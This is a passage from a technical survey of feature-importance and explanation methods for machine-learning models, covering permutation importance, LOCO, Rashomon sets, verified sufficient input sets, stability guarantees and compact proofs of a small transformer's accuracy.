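Even at r = 0 the two differ by a factor of two, because the original model uses a shuffled value as if it were correct, whereas a model retrained without the feature in effect uses the feature's average. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any perfect predictor under squared error, permutation importance with independent features is twice the *total index*, the average variance that remains in the output once every other feature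 is fixed.

LOCO compares two models, so it does not show how much either model relies on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the training algorithm. LOCO measures intrinsic importance only if both models are close to the best possible.

### Why shuffling makes a model extrapolate

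At a correlation of 0.9, x1 and x2 are usually both high or both low in real cases, but shuffling x1 often pairs high values with low ones. If the features are normally distributed, x1 and x2 differ by more in over half of the shuffled pairs than they do in 95% of the real ones. Permutation importance therefore depends heavily on the model's outputs for combinations of values that were almost absent from its training data. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

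A linear model extends its plane into the empty corners, which happens to be correct in the example above, but flexible models extrapolate differently. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases in which y depended only on x1, while x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. In the empty corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, each tree can only return an average of training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest's output there depends on both features, so shuffling x2 increases the loss and makes an irrelevant feature look important. Neural networks had less systematic errors, and networks trained on fresh samples of the same kind gave widely different predictions where there was no training data.

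In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 cases, x1 to x5 all had a coefficient of 1 and x9 had 1.2. With independent features, every kind of model ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, linear models still ranked them correctly, but forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9.

The forest's predictions change with x2 in the corners that contain no data, so permutation importance, like marginal Shapley values, describes the model accurately but can mislead about real cases.

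Hooker and Mentch also compared rankings on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature ranked high under the standard permutation measure for forests but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling the temperatures. The dataset also includes how warm the day felt, and a retrained forest can probably use that instead of the actual temperature.

*Conditional permutation* keeps the shuffled cases realistic by exchanging a feature's values only between cases that match on all the other features. Exact matches are rare, so Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others, shuffling only the prediction errors, and adding them back. This workaround assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. It also fails for yes-or-no features, such as whether someone has made a late payment, because adding a shuffled error can produce a value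 like 0.7 instead of 0 or 1.

Borgonovo and colleagues refine the procedure by converting each feature to a normal scale according to its rank and converting it back at the end, so that no value can fall outside the range in the data. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal, a condition known as a Gaussian copula. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) warn that samplers based on this condition perform poorly in practice because the correlations are hard to estimate.

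### Credit shared by correlated features

In the linear example, conditional permutation of x1 gives 2(1 − r²), which is 0.38 at r = 0.9. This is again twice the LOCO importance, so the two measures differ only in scale, and both count only what a feature adds to the others. The LOCO importance of x2 is also 0.19 at r = 0.9. A reader who saw only these two small LOCO values might drop both features, which would raise the squared error by 3.8.

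In *iLOCO*, Little, Zheng and Allen (2025) propose checking for this by adding the LOCO scores of two features and subtracting the score for removing both. Here this gives 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42. A strongly negative value indicates that the features matter but can replace each other. A positive value indicates an interaction, meaning the features are worth more together than separately.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) instead divides the shared credit among the features. The method transforms the features into independent ones, measures the importance of each, and passes that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each is connected to the independent ones. For a linear model with normally distributed features, the scores add up to the variance of the predictions.

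| Importance in y = x1 + x2 + noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, permutation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, conditional permutation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| x1, LOCO | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| x1, disentangled | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| x1 and x2 together, LOCO | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |

As the correlation increases, the disentangled score rises and the LOCO score falls. Du and colleagues argue that LOCO suits selecting features and their score suits describing where the predictive signal appears. Like conditional Shapley values, their scores assign importance to features that the model doesn't use. If y depends only on x1 and r = 0.9, the disentangled score is 0.59 for x1 and 0.41 for x2, although the LOCO score of x2 is zero. The disentangled scores also depend on the method used to make the features independent.

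### Confidence intervals for importance

The simplest interval for LOCO comes from splitting the data. The analyst trains both models on one part and computes d, the reduced model's loss minus the full model's loss, for each of n held-out cases. The estimate is the average of these differences, and if s is their standard deviation, an approximate 95% interval is

average of d ± 1.96 × s/√n.

Suppose r = 0.9, the noise in the linear example has variance 1, and the analyst holds out 738 cases. If both models are exact, the differences have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.91. If the sample average is also 0.19, the interval is 0.19 ± 0.066, or about 0.12 to 0.26. For their pairwise measure, Little and colleagues prove that the coverage of such intervals approaches the promised level as the number of test cases grows, provided extreme differences are rare enough.

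This interval describes two particular trained models. Extending it to intrinsic importance requires an argument about how far those models are from the best possible predictors. Williamson and colleagues show that, for many measures of performance, small fitting errors barely reduce performance because it is nearly flat around its maximum. With squared error, predictions that differ from the best ones by 0.1 on average (as a root mean square) add only 0.01 to the loss. For the interval to apply to intrinsic importance, the fitting errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that their squares shrink faster than the sampling error.

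### When the true importance is zero

The argument fails for a feature that adds nothing to the others. The best predictors with and without it are then identical, so the difference in their losses is zero for every case and has no sampling error. Any difference observed in the data comes from imperfect training.

For example, suppose a feature is useless, but the full model's predictions happen to miss the best possible ones by 0.10 and the reduced model's by 0.15, with unrelated errors. The expected difference in loss is 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125. With 10,000 test cases and noise of variance 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.020. Because the interval excludes zero, the feature appears to have a small but definite importance, although the interval is valid only for the difference in loss between these two models.

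Williamson and colleagues address this by testing the two models on separate cases. The noise then no longer cancels out, so the standard error cannot shrink to zero. With 5,000 cases for each model, the interval in this example becomes about −0.04 to 0.07. The training error of 0.0125 remains, but it is small compared with the width of the interval. Using separate cases can seriously reduce precision. In the earlier example with 738 cases and a true importance of 0.19, testing each model on a separate half of the cases widens the margin from 0.066 to 0.22, and the interval then includes zero.

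The same difficulty affects Shapley values computed from the performance of the best predictor on each group of features. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) also splits the sample, and tests whether the importance is at most some chosen δ. This is often the better hypothesis for a lender, since a data field that barely improves predictions isn't worth buying.

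Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue for conditional permutation because it uses the same model for both losses. They prove that its estimate for a useless feature tends to zero if either the model has learned to ignore the feature or the new values come from the correct distribution. In the first case, changing the feature's value doesn't affect the prediction, however unrealistic the new value is. In the second, the new values are distributed like the real ones, so the expected loss stays the same even if the model wrongly uses the feature. LOCO lacks this guarantee because the errors of two separately trained models have to cancel. In linear settings, the bias of conditional permutation shrinks quadratically and that of LOCO only linearly. The standard error of conditional permutation still collapses at zero importance, so their test needs a correction to the estimated variance.

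Splitting also leaves less data for training. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) builds on an earlier method that avoids this by averaging many small models, each trained on a random subset of cases and features (a "minipatch"). To predict case i fairly, the analyst averages only the models that did not train on it. To predict it without feature j, the analyst averages only the models that used neither case i nor feature j. Every case can then serve for both training and testing, and no model needs retraining.

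Random subsets work badly when only a few of many features matter, because most of the small models miss all the useful ones. Cheng and Zheng's version trains in rounds and samples features more often if they had high LOCO scores in the previous round. The scores and the sampling therefore depend on each other, but Cheng and Zheng prove that the intervals still reach their stated coverage in large samples, for any bounded base model. In their simulations with 500 features and 200 cases, the new ensembles predicted substantially better than those with uniform sampling. The intervals are for a feature's importance to the trained ensemble, so a lender cannot use them for a different model.

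### An experiment by Bank of England staff

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published *Explainability in machine learning*, a test of four popular methods, on the Bank's staff blog, where authors give their own views. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where most correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, but a few were stronger. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network to each version, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared the resulting rankings of the top ten features with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

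With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods are unreliable under realistic conditions.

The results are strong evidence against reading such rankings as facts about what drives an outcome, but weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models. The experiment scores each explanation against the weights that generated the data, while permutation importance and the usual SHAP values describe the trained model. If a forest has learned to use one feature in place of another, an accurate explanation of the forest will not match those weights, so the scores combine the model's errors with the explanation's.

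Hooker and Mentch proved that in a linear regression, a feature's permutation importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. Any misranking of features in a linear regression must therefore come from the fitted coefficients or from unequal variances, not shuffling.

LOCO would fail the same test even if it were calculated perfectly. A feature with a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with another feature has a LOCO importance of 0.19, while an independent feature with a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 0.25. LOCO ranks the second feature higher, which is correct for deciding which of the two to stop collecting.

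Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group. In the linear example, this would mean reporting the joint score of 3.8 instead of the two misleading scores of 0.19. They add that defining the groups can be a research task in itself when there are many correlated features.

### The range over all good models

Even a perfectly measured reliance on a feature may depend on which model the lender happened to train. Many different models often predict almost equally well, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by dividing its expected loss after shuffling the feature by its ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. They then take a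 class of models, keep those whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model, and report the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among them, called the *model class reliance*.

In the linear example with noise of variance 1, shuffling x1 raises the best model's loss from 1 to 3, so its reliance on x1 is 3. Among all linear models whose loss is at most 10% higher than the best model's, reliance on x1 ranges from about 2.2 to 3.4 when the features are independent. At r = 0.9 it ranges from 1.2 to 6.1, because the features can replace each other. At this correlation, models with coefficients of about 1.7 and 0.3, in either order, predict almost as well as the true one.

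The range is also connected to LOCO. Dropping x1 adds 0.19 to the loss, so every model within 10% of the best must use x1, and the lower end of the range stays above 1. With a tolerance of 20%, some good models don't use x1 and the lower end falls to 1. Every good model in the class needs the feature if the lower end is high, and none relies on it much if the upper end is close to 1.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, but its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, were public, so they studied models that predict these scores. Among models with a loss at most about 10% above the reference model's, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Allowing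 for sampling error raises the upper limit for race and sex to 1.73. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest one.

That conclusion assumes that some good model in the class relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. Low reliance on race also would not show that the tool is fair, because prior convictions can partly stand in for race, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

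Calculating the range requires searching through all the good models. Fisher and colleagues do this for linear and kernel models, and leave neural networks as an open problem. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) shows how to list every nearly optimal small tree, so an analyst can compute each tree's reliance on the feature and take the minimum and maximum.

A separate range for each feature doesn't show how the features trade off. In the linear example, x1 and x2 can each have a reliance as low as 1.2, but not in the same good model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all the features as one point in a cloud. A range also doesn't show whether most good models lie near one end. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore uses a feature's importance in all the good models. It also reports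 that existing importance measures for such sets of models are unstable.

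## Inputs proved or certified sufficient for a prediction

Attributions and importance measures assign each feature a number. A rejected applicant may find it more useful to have a short list of facts from their application that guarantee the decision, whatever the rest of the application contains. Such a list is called a sufficient set, the concept that Marques-Silva and Huang used to criticize SHAP scores.

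Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent default, and also anyone who combines a low income with a large loan. Let x1, x2 and x3 equal 1 for a recent default, a low income and a large loan. The rule is then

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3),

where 1 means refusal. For an applicant with all three problems, (1, 1, 1), the default alone guarantees the refusal, so {x1} is sufficient. The low income and the large loan also guarantee it together, so {x2, x3} is sufficient too. Both sets are *minimal*, because neither stays sufficient if it loses a feature. Only {x1} is also *minimum*, meaning that no sufficient set is smaller.

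*Counterfactual explanations*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017, describe a change that would have reversed the decision. This applicant has two minimal ones. The applicant could clear the default and raise their income, {x1, x2}, or clear the default and ask for a smaller loan, {x1, x3}. An applicant told only that the default was enough for a refusal may clear it and reapply, but the lender will refuse again because of the income and the loan.

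Sufficient sets and counterfactuals determine each other. Any change that reverses the decision must alter at least one feature in every sufficient set, since keeping all the features in any one of them fixed guarantees the original decision. Conversely, if a group of features overlaps every sufficient set, the features outside the group cannot be sufficient, so some change within the group reverses the decision. The minimal counterfactuals are therefore the minimal sets of features that include at least one feature from each minimal sufficient set. If the minimal sufficient sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}, the minimal counterfactuals are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, and applying the same rule to these counterfactuals gives back the sufficient sets.

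### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient set is a *deletion algorithm*. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the prediction still cannot change, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again permanently. One pass is enough because freeing more features later can only make the prediction easier to change.

In the lending example, suppose the algorithm tries to free the features in the order x1, x2, x3. It can free x1, because x2 and x3 still guarantee the refusal. It must then keep x2, because (0, 0, 1) leads to approval, and x3, because (0, 1, 0) does too. The result is {x2, x3}, and the failed attempts to free x2 and x3 also produce both minimal counterfactuals. If the algorithm tries x1 last, the result is {x1}. The order therefore affects the size of the result, and a minimal set may be much larger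 than the smallest sufficient set.

Anyone can check each step by hand for a rule with three yes-or-no features, but a neural network needs a *verifier*, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and searches for a proof that the property holds everywhere in the region. Here the region contains every input that matches x on the fixed features and differs from x by at most ε on each of the others, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same. If the verifier succeeds, it has proved this for infinitely many inputs, with no sampling error and no assumption about who applies.

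These proofs take a lot of computation. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network is linear and easy to check. But N units have up to 2^N patterns. Exact verifiers rule out most patterns without trying them, but the problem is still NP-hard. The deletion algorithm also needs one verifier query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit.

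Faster verifiers calculate bounds instead of exact outputs. They start with the range of each input, work out a range for every neuron in the next layer, and continue to the output. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the prediction cannot change. But the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose two hidden units both equal an input that lies between 0 and 2, and the output is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 1, but a calculation that treats the units separately gives a range from −1 to 3. Because of these wide ranges, the verifier may fail to approve a sufficient set, though it never approves an insufficient one. The deletion algorithm then keeps features that it could have freed, so its answer is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

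### Smaller networks and larger batches

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up each query by first running it on a smaller, *abstract* network. They replace groups of neurons that behave alike, such as neurons whose outputs are all close to 1, with the range of values those neurons can take. The abstract network returns a range of scores that always contains the original network's score, so any set of inputs proved sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original.

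A proof can fail because of the original network or because of the wide ranges, so the algorithm takes the input on which the proof failed and runs it through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature must stay fixed. If not, the algorithm restores some of the removed neurons and tries again. It begins with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step. On the largest task, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

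The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The digit network has fully connected layers of 200 neurons, and the other two each have two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Given enough time, the new method finds the same set as the standard deletion algorithm, so the tests compared set sizes under a time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds, depending on the task.

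| Task | Minutes per image, standard | Minutes per image, with abstraction | Pixels fixed at the time limit, standard | Pixels fixed at the time limit, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (784 pixels) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 409 | 204 |
| Objects (1,024 pixels) | 31 | 20 | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 392 | 171 | 502 | 231 |

The size of the sufficient set varies widely between images. For traffic signs, the standard deviation with abstraction is 234 pixels, slightly more than the mean. The size also depends on the order in which the algorithm considers the features. On the digits, the sets averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, compared with 231 when it went through the image in order.

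*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once, which avoids having to choose an order. Testing each pixel separately and freeing all those that pass would be invalid. In the lending example, either x1 or x2 can be freed alone, but freeing both allows an approval.

FAME instead uses a verifier based on linear bounds to calculate how much freeing each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival in the worst case. The algorithm can then free any batch of pixels whose reductions add up to no more than the lead over every rival. Suppose the guaranteed lead is 10 points over one rival and 20 over another. Freeing pixel A could reduce these leads by 2 and 8 points, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. Freeing all three could reduce the first lead by 12 points, which is more than the 10 available, but freeing only A and C could reduce the leads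 by at most 5 and 11. Finding the largest batch that stays within the leads is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard with several rivals. FAME uses a greedy rule that calculates the largest share of any lead each pixel could remove and first takes the pixel for which that share is smallest, which is C in this example.

The verifier overestimates how much each pixel can affect the prediction if it assumes that every pixel may vary at once. FAME therefore first considers inputs in which at most m pixels vary, frees a batch of at most m pixels, and recalculates the estimates with all the pixels freed so far allowed to vary. The paper compares FAME with VERIX+, an established tool that uses an exact verifier. Each table cell gives the average number of fixed pixels and the average time.

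| Network | VERIX+ | FAME alone | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

Only VERIX+ guarantees a minimal set, meaning one from which no input can be removed without losing sufficiency. FAME alone can still end with a smaller set, because a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. For example, {x2, x3} is minimal but larger than {x1}. The FAME paper describes its sets as consistently smaller than those of VERIX+, but they were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network.

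These networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have only 20 hidden neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory on it, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports the average number of freed pixels as 476 in one place and 241 in another, which leaves either 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels in the explanation. Knowing that most of an image is needed to guarantee its classification tells a reader little about why the network chose that class.

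### What the proofs quantify over

All of these sets depend on ε, the amount by which the free pixels may change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The 204 fixed pixels of a digit therefore guarantee its class only against changes to the other pixels that are too faint to see.

Allowing larger changes requires larger sets. In a separate test on the digits, the average set grew from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. If no change within ε can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient. The network is then robust to small changes at that input, but readers could easily take an empty explanation to mean that no pixel matters. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of the averages in the table.

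The main objection to formal explanations is that the proof must hold for inputs that never occur. Suppose that, in practice, every applicant with a low income asks for a large loan. Then x2 = 1 alone determines the prediction in every real case, but the proof still requires {x2, x3} because it must also cover a combination that never occurs. In an image with hundreds of pixels, nearly all the combinations the verifier considers are noise that no camera would produce, and a single one that changes the prediction is enough to keep a pixel in the set.

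For tabular data, the lender can add known constraints to the query, such as that a credit file cannot be older than its owner. But nobody has a formula for the set of realistic photographs. Constraints can also make a feature that the model never uses appear in the explanation, because it always matches one that the model does use, as with conditional Shapley values. And sometimes the unrealistic inputs are the ones that matter, because an attacker can add noise to an image to make a network misclassify it.

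The other reply is to tolerate rare exceptions. A set is *probabilistically sufficient* if the prediction stays the same in at least, say, 95% of cases when the remaining features are drawn from a stated distribution. These sets can be smaller, and estimating that percentage to within 5 points takes only 738 random draws. The analyst has to choose the distribution, as when defining the value function in a Shapley calculation.

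When a set only has to meet a probability threshold, fixing another feature can make a sufficient set insufficient, which in one respect makes a good set harder to find. In Marques-Silva and Huang's decision tree with four yes-or-no features, the output is 0 for 13 of the 16 inputs, so the empty set is sufficient at a threshold of 80%. Once x1 is fixed at 0, the output is 0 for only 5 of the remaining 8 inputs, or 62.5%. A deletion algorithm that removes features one at a time could therefore stop at a set from which it cannot remove any single feature, even though removing several together would work.

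### Anchors

The best-known probabilistic method is Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018. It searches for a rule, such as "the applicant has a recent default", with high *precision* (the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input being explained) and high *coverage* (the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule). The method starts from an empty rule, adds conditions, and samples inputs to estimate each candidate's precision. It selects the rule with the highest coverage among those that probably exceed a chosen precision, such as 95%.

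If the three features in the lending example are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, "recent default" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. "Low income and large loan" has the same precision but a coverage of only 25%. "Low income" has a coverage of 50% but a precision of 75%.

Precision can be high for reasons that have little to do with the rule. If 90% of applicants have a recent default, the precision of "low income" rises to 95%, which would make it an acceptable anchor. But the lender refuses 92.5% of all applicants, so low income hardly affects the chance of refusal. To see this, a reader needs the overall refusal rate as well as the precision.

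Bassan and colleagues tested whether the sets of pixels that Anchors selects are strictly sufficient. On 100 images per task, the sets were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the objects and 17% of the traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the proofs took minutes or hours. The failures do not contradict Anchors' own claim, which allows exceptions. That guarantee is much weaker than strict sufficiency, since a rule can keep its prediction in 9,999 of 10,000 random draws and still fail a worst-case test with changes of 0.01.

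They also report that 93% of the pixels in their traffic-sign explanations lay on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. A higher share makes the explanations look more sensible, but it is not evidence that they are more accurate, because a network may rely on the background.

### A certificate for a smoothed classifier

Proofs of sufficiency let the other pixels vary slightly. Other studies hide those pixels completely and examine how the prediction changes as they are revealed. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) identifies a goldfish. It still does so when given only the quarter of the patches that SHAP scores highest, but revealing one more patch changes its answer to an axolotl.

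Xue and colleagues call a selection of features *stable* if the prediction stays the same whichever further features are revealed. With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, combinations to check. They therefore guarantee stability only up to a radius r, which covers every way of revealing at most r further features. Later work calls this *hard stability*.

*Multiplicative smoothing* makes such a guarantee possible for any network by replacing the network with an averaged classifier. It keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the network's class probabilities over many such random masks. Revealing one more feature can then change a class probability by at most λ, because the feature makes no difference in the share 1 − λ of masks that hide it and can change the probability by at most 1 in the rest.

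Each revealed feature can therefore lower the leading class's probability by λ and raise the runner-up's by λ, which reduces the gap between them by at most 2λ. The prediction is safe up to a radius of

r = (gap between the top two class probabilities) / 2λ.

If λ is 1/8 and the gap is 0.6, r is 2.4, so adding any two patches cannot change the prediction. Averaging over every possible mask would take 2^64 runs, but the proof does not require independent masking. Xue and colleagues construct 64 masks in which each feature is visible exactly the required number of times, so 64 runs give a certificate without sampling error.

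The guarantee is limited because the gap cannot exceed 1. Even a completely confident classifier gets a radius of only one patch at λ = 1/2, two at 1/4 and four at 1/8. A larger radius requires hiding more of the image, which reduces accuracy. In the experiments, the convolutional network ResNet50 lost the most accuracy, and two transformers lost less. Searches for counterexamples on 250 images often found none until about half of the input had been added. The true radius is therefore probably much larger than the certified one in many cases, although a failed search does not prove this.

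The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it explains a deployed system only if the owner deploys the smoothed version and accepts its lower accuracy.

### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid smoothing by requiring that the prediction stay the same for most, rather than all, ways of revealing up to r further features. They call this property *soft stability*, and the share of ways that leave the prediction unchanged the *stability rate*. The rate can be estimated for any model by sampling combinations of further features at random and counting how many leave the prediction unchanged. Jin and colleagues used 150 runs of the model, enough by Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points at 90% confidence.

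An analyst needs even fewer runs if every sampled combination leaves the prediction unchanged. After 22 such runs, the analyst can be 90% confident that at most 10% of combinations change the prediction. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify hard stability. That name is too strong because hard stability allows no exceptions, and a sample cannot rule them out unless it includes every combination.

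The tests covered 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts, and each explanation selected the top quarter of the features. For the image models, selections by LIME and SHAP were more stable than those by gradient-based methods, and every method beat random selection. For the language model, the methods were hard to tell apart. The sampled guarantees extended to far larger radii than those from multiplicative smoothing, which disappear beyond 1/2λ. The two are not directly comparable, because the smoothing certificate covers every combination within its radius and the sampled one covers only a share of them.

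Mild smoothing, which keeps each feature with a probability of at least 1/2, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was clearest for convolutional networks. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the rate if the output's distance from the decision boundary stays the same. For example, keeping each feature with a probability of 1/2 raises a bound of 60% to 80%. But smoothing may also move the output closer to the boundary, so the theorem does not guarantee that the rate itself improves.

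### What "95% stable" leaves open

An explanation of a photograph can be 95% stable at a radius of 3 even if revealing any one or two hidden patches changes the prediction. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, each photograph has 196 patches, of which 49 are selected and 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to reveal at most three hidden patches, and 98% of them reveal exactly three. The stability rate would therefore be about 98% if the prediction changed whenever one or two patches were revealed but never when three were.

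The rate can also stay high when a few hidden patches would change the prediction. Each hidden patch appears in only 2% of the combinations, so two patches that each change the prediction whenever they are visible would lower the rate only to 96%. A user would want to know which patch changes the prediction from goldfish to axolotl, but the rate does not identify it.

At a large radius, such as 100 patches, the rate mostly describes what happens when about half of the hidden patches are revealed. About 95% of the possible combinations within that limit reveal between 62 and 85 patches, because there are more combinations of those sizes. The rate would hardly change if the limit were 90 or 110. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that calculates a separate rate for each number of added patches and reports the lowest. This would expose a network that is unstable to single additions, but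 one decisive patch would still lower the rate for single additions by only 0.7 percentage points.

With 150 samples, a measured rate of 95% is compatible with a true rate of 85%. The true rate itself depends on how the software hides a patch, since a network may respond differently to black squares than to blurred ones.

The stability rate compares predictions on partly hidden images with one another, not with the prediction on the full image. If the network classifies the full photograph as a turtle but the selected patches as a coral reef, and keeps predicting a reef as more patches are revealed, the explanation is 100% stable even though it explains the wrong prediction. Xue and colleagues treat agreement with the full image as a separate property, *consistency*, which takes only two runs of the model to check.

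## Proving a model's accuracy from an account of its internal workings

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs, whereas each proof of sufficiency covers one prediction. The paper shortens its proof by using an account of how the network works, which the verifiers that find proofs of sufficiency don't need. Such accounts come from *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out from a network's weights which algorithm the network carries out.

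Running a small network on every possible input establishes its accuracy, but can take a lot of computation. A correct account of how the network works should make most of that computation unnecessary and so allow a short proof, called a *compact proof*. If the account is wrong or incomplete, the resulting proof should be long or establish little. A compact proof therefore tests the account as well as guaranteeing something about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess any account of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity.

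### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with a single layer and 8,320 parameters. It first turns each number into a list of 32 values. An *attention head* then scores each of the four positions, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum. This produces four positive weights that add up to 1, which the head uses to average information from the four positions. A direct path also carries the last number to the output, where the network scores all 64 possible answers and returns the one with the highest score.

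Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average they were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

To find the mechanism, the researchers multiplied the weight matrices together into tables. One table gives the attention score for each combination of the last number and the number receiving attention. The score hardly depends on the last number, but it rises by about 1.24 when the number receiving attention increases by one. Each number therefore gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one smaller. In the sequence 20, 50, 49, 30, the 50 gets 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest.

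Another table shows how attention affects the answer scores. Full attention to 50 would raise the score for the answer 50 about 22 points above that of a typical other answer, so the head in effect copies whatever it attends to. With the attention divided 77 to 23, the answer 50 scores about 12 points higher than 49. The direct path changes scores by only about 2.5 points, and the order of the numbers has little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 of the 16,777,216 possible sequences contain no larger number.

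### A program that returns a guaranteed minimum

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

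Because the argument covers all possible weights, a mistaken account of the mechanism can lower the guarantee but cannot make it false. A program that always returns 0 is valid and requires no computation. A brute-force program runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences and returns its exact accuracy. The paper estimates that this takes 2^47 operations, or about 141 trillion. This seems high for such a small network, but brute force would still be by far the longest proof even if the true figure were a hundred times lower. Each additional number in the sequence would multiply the number of cases by 64.

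Sampling is a simpler way to estimate the network's accuracy. The usual 738 random cases are enough for a 5-point margin of error, without any understanding of the network. Unlike sampling, a compact proof gives certainty and tests the account of the mechanism.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The *cubic proof* uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence 20, 30, 50, 10, and compare the right answer, 50, with any wrong one. Leaving aside the effect of order, the right answer scores higher if

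A + h(20) + h(30) > 0,

where A depends only on the largest number and the last one, and h(t) is the contribution of another number t. This sum is halfway between A + 2h(20) and A + 2h(30), which decide the same comparison for the simpler sequences 20, 20, 50, 10 and 30, 30, 50, 10. If the network is right on both simpler sequences, it must be right on the original.

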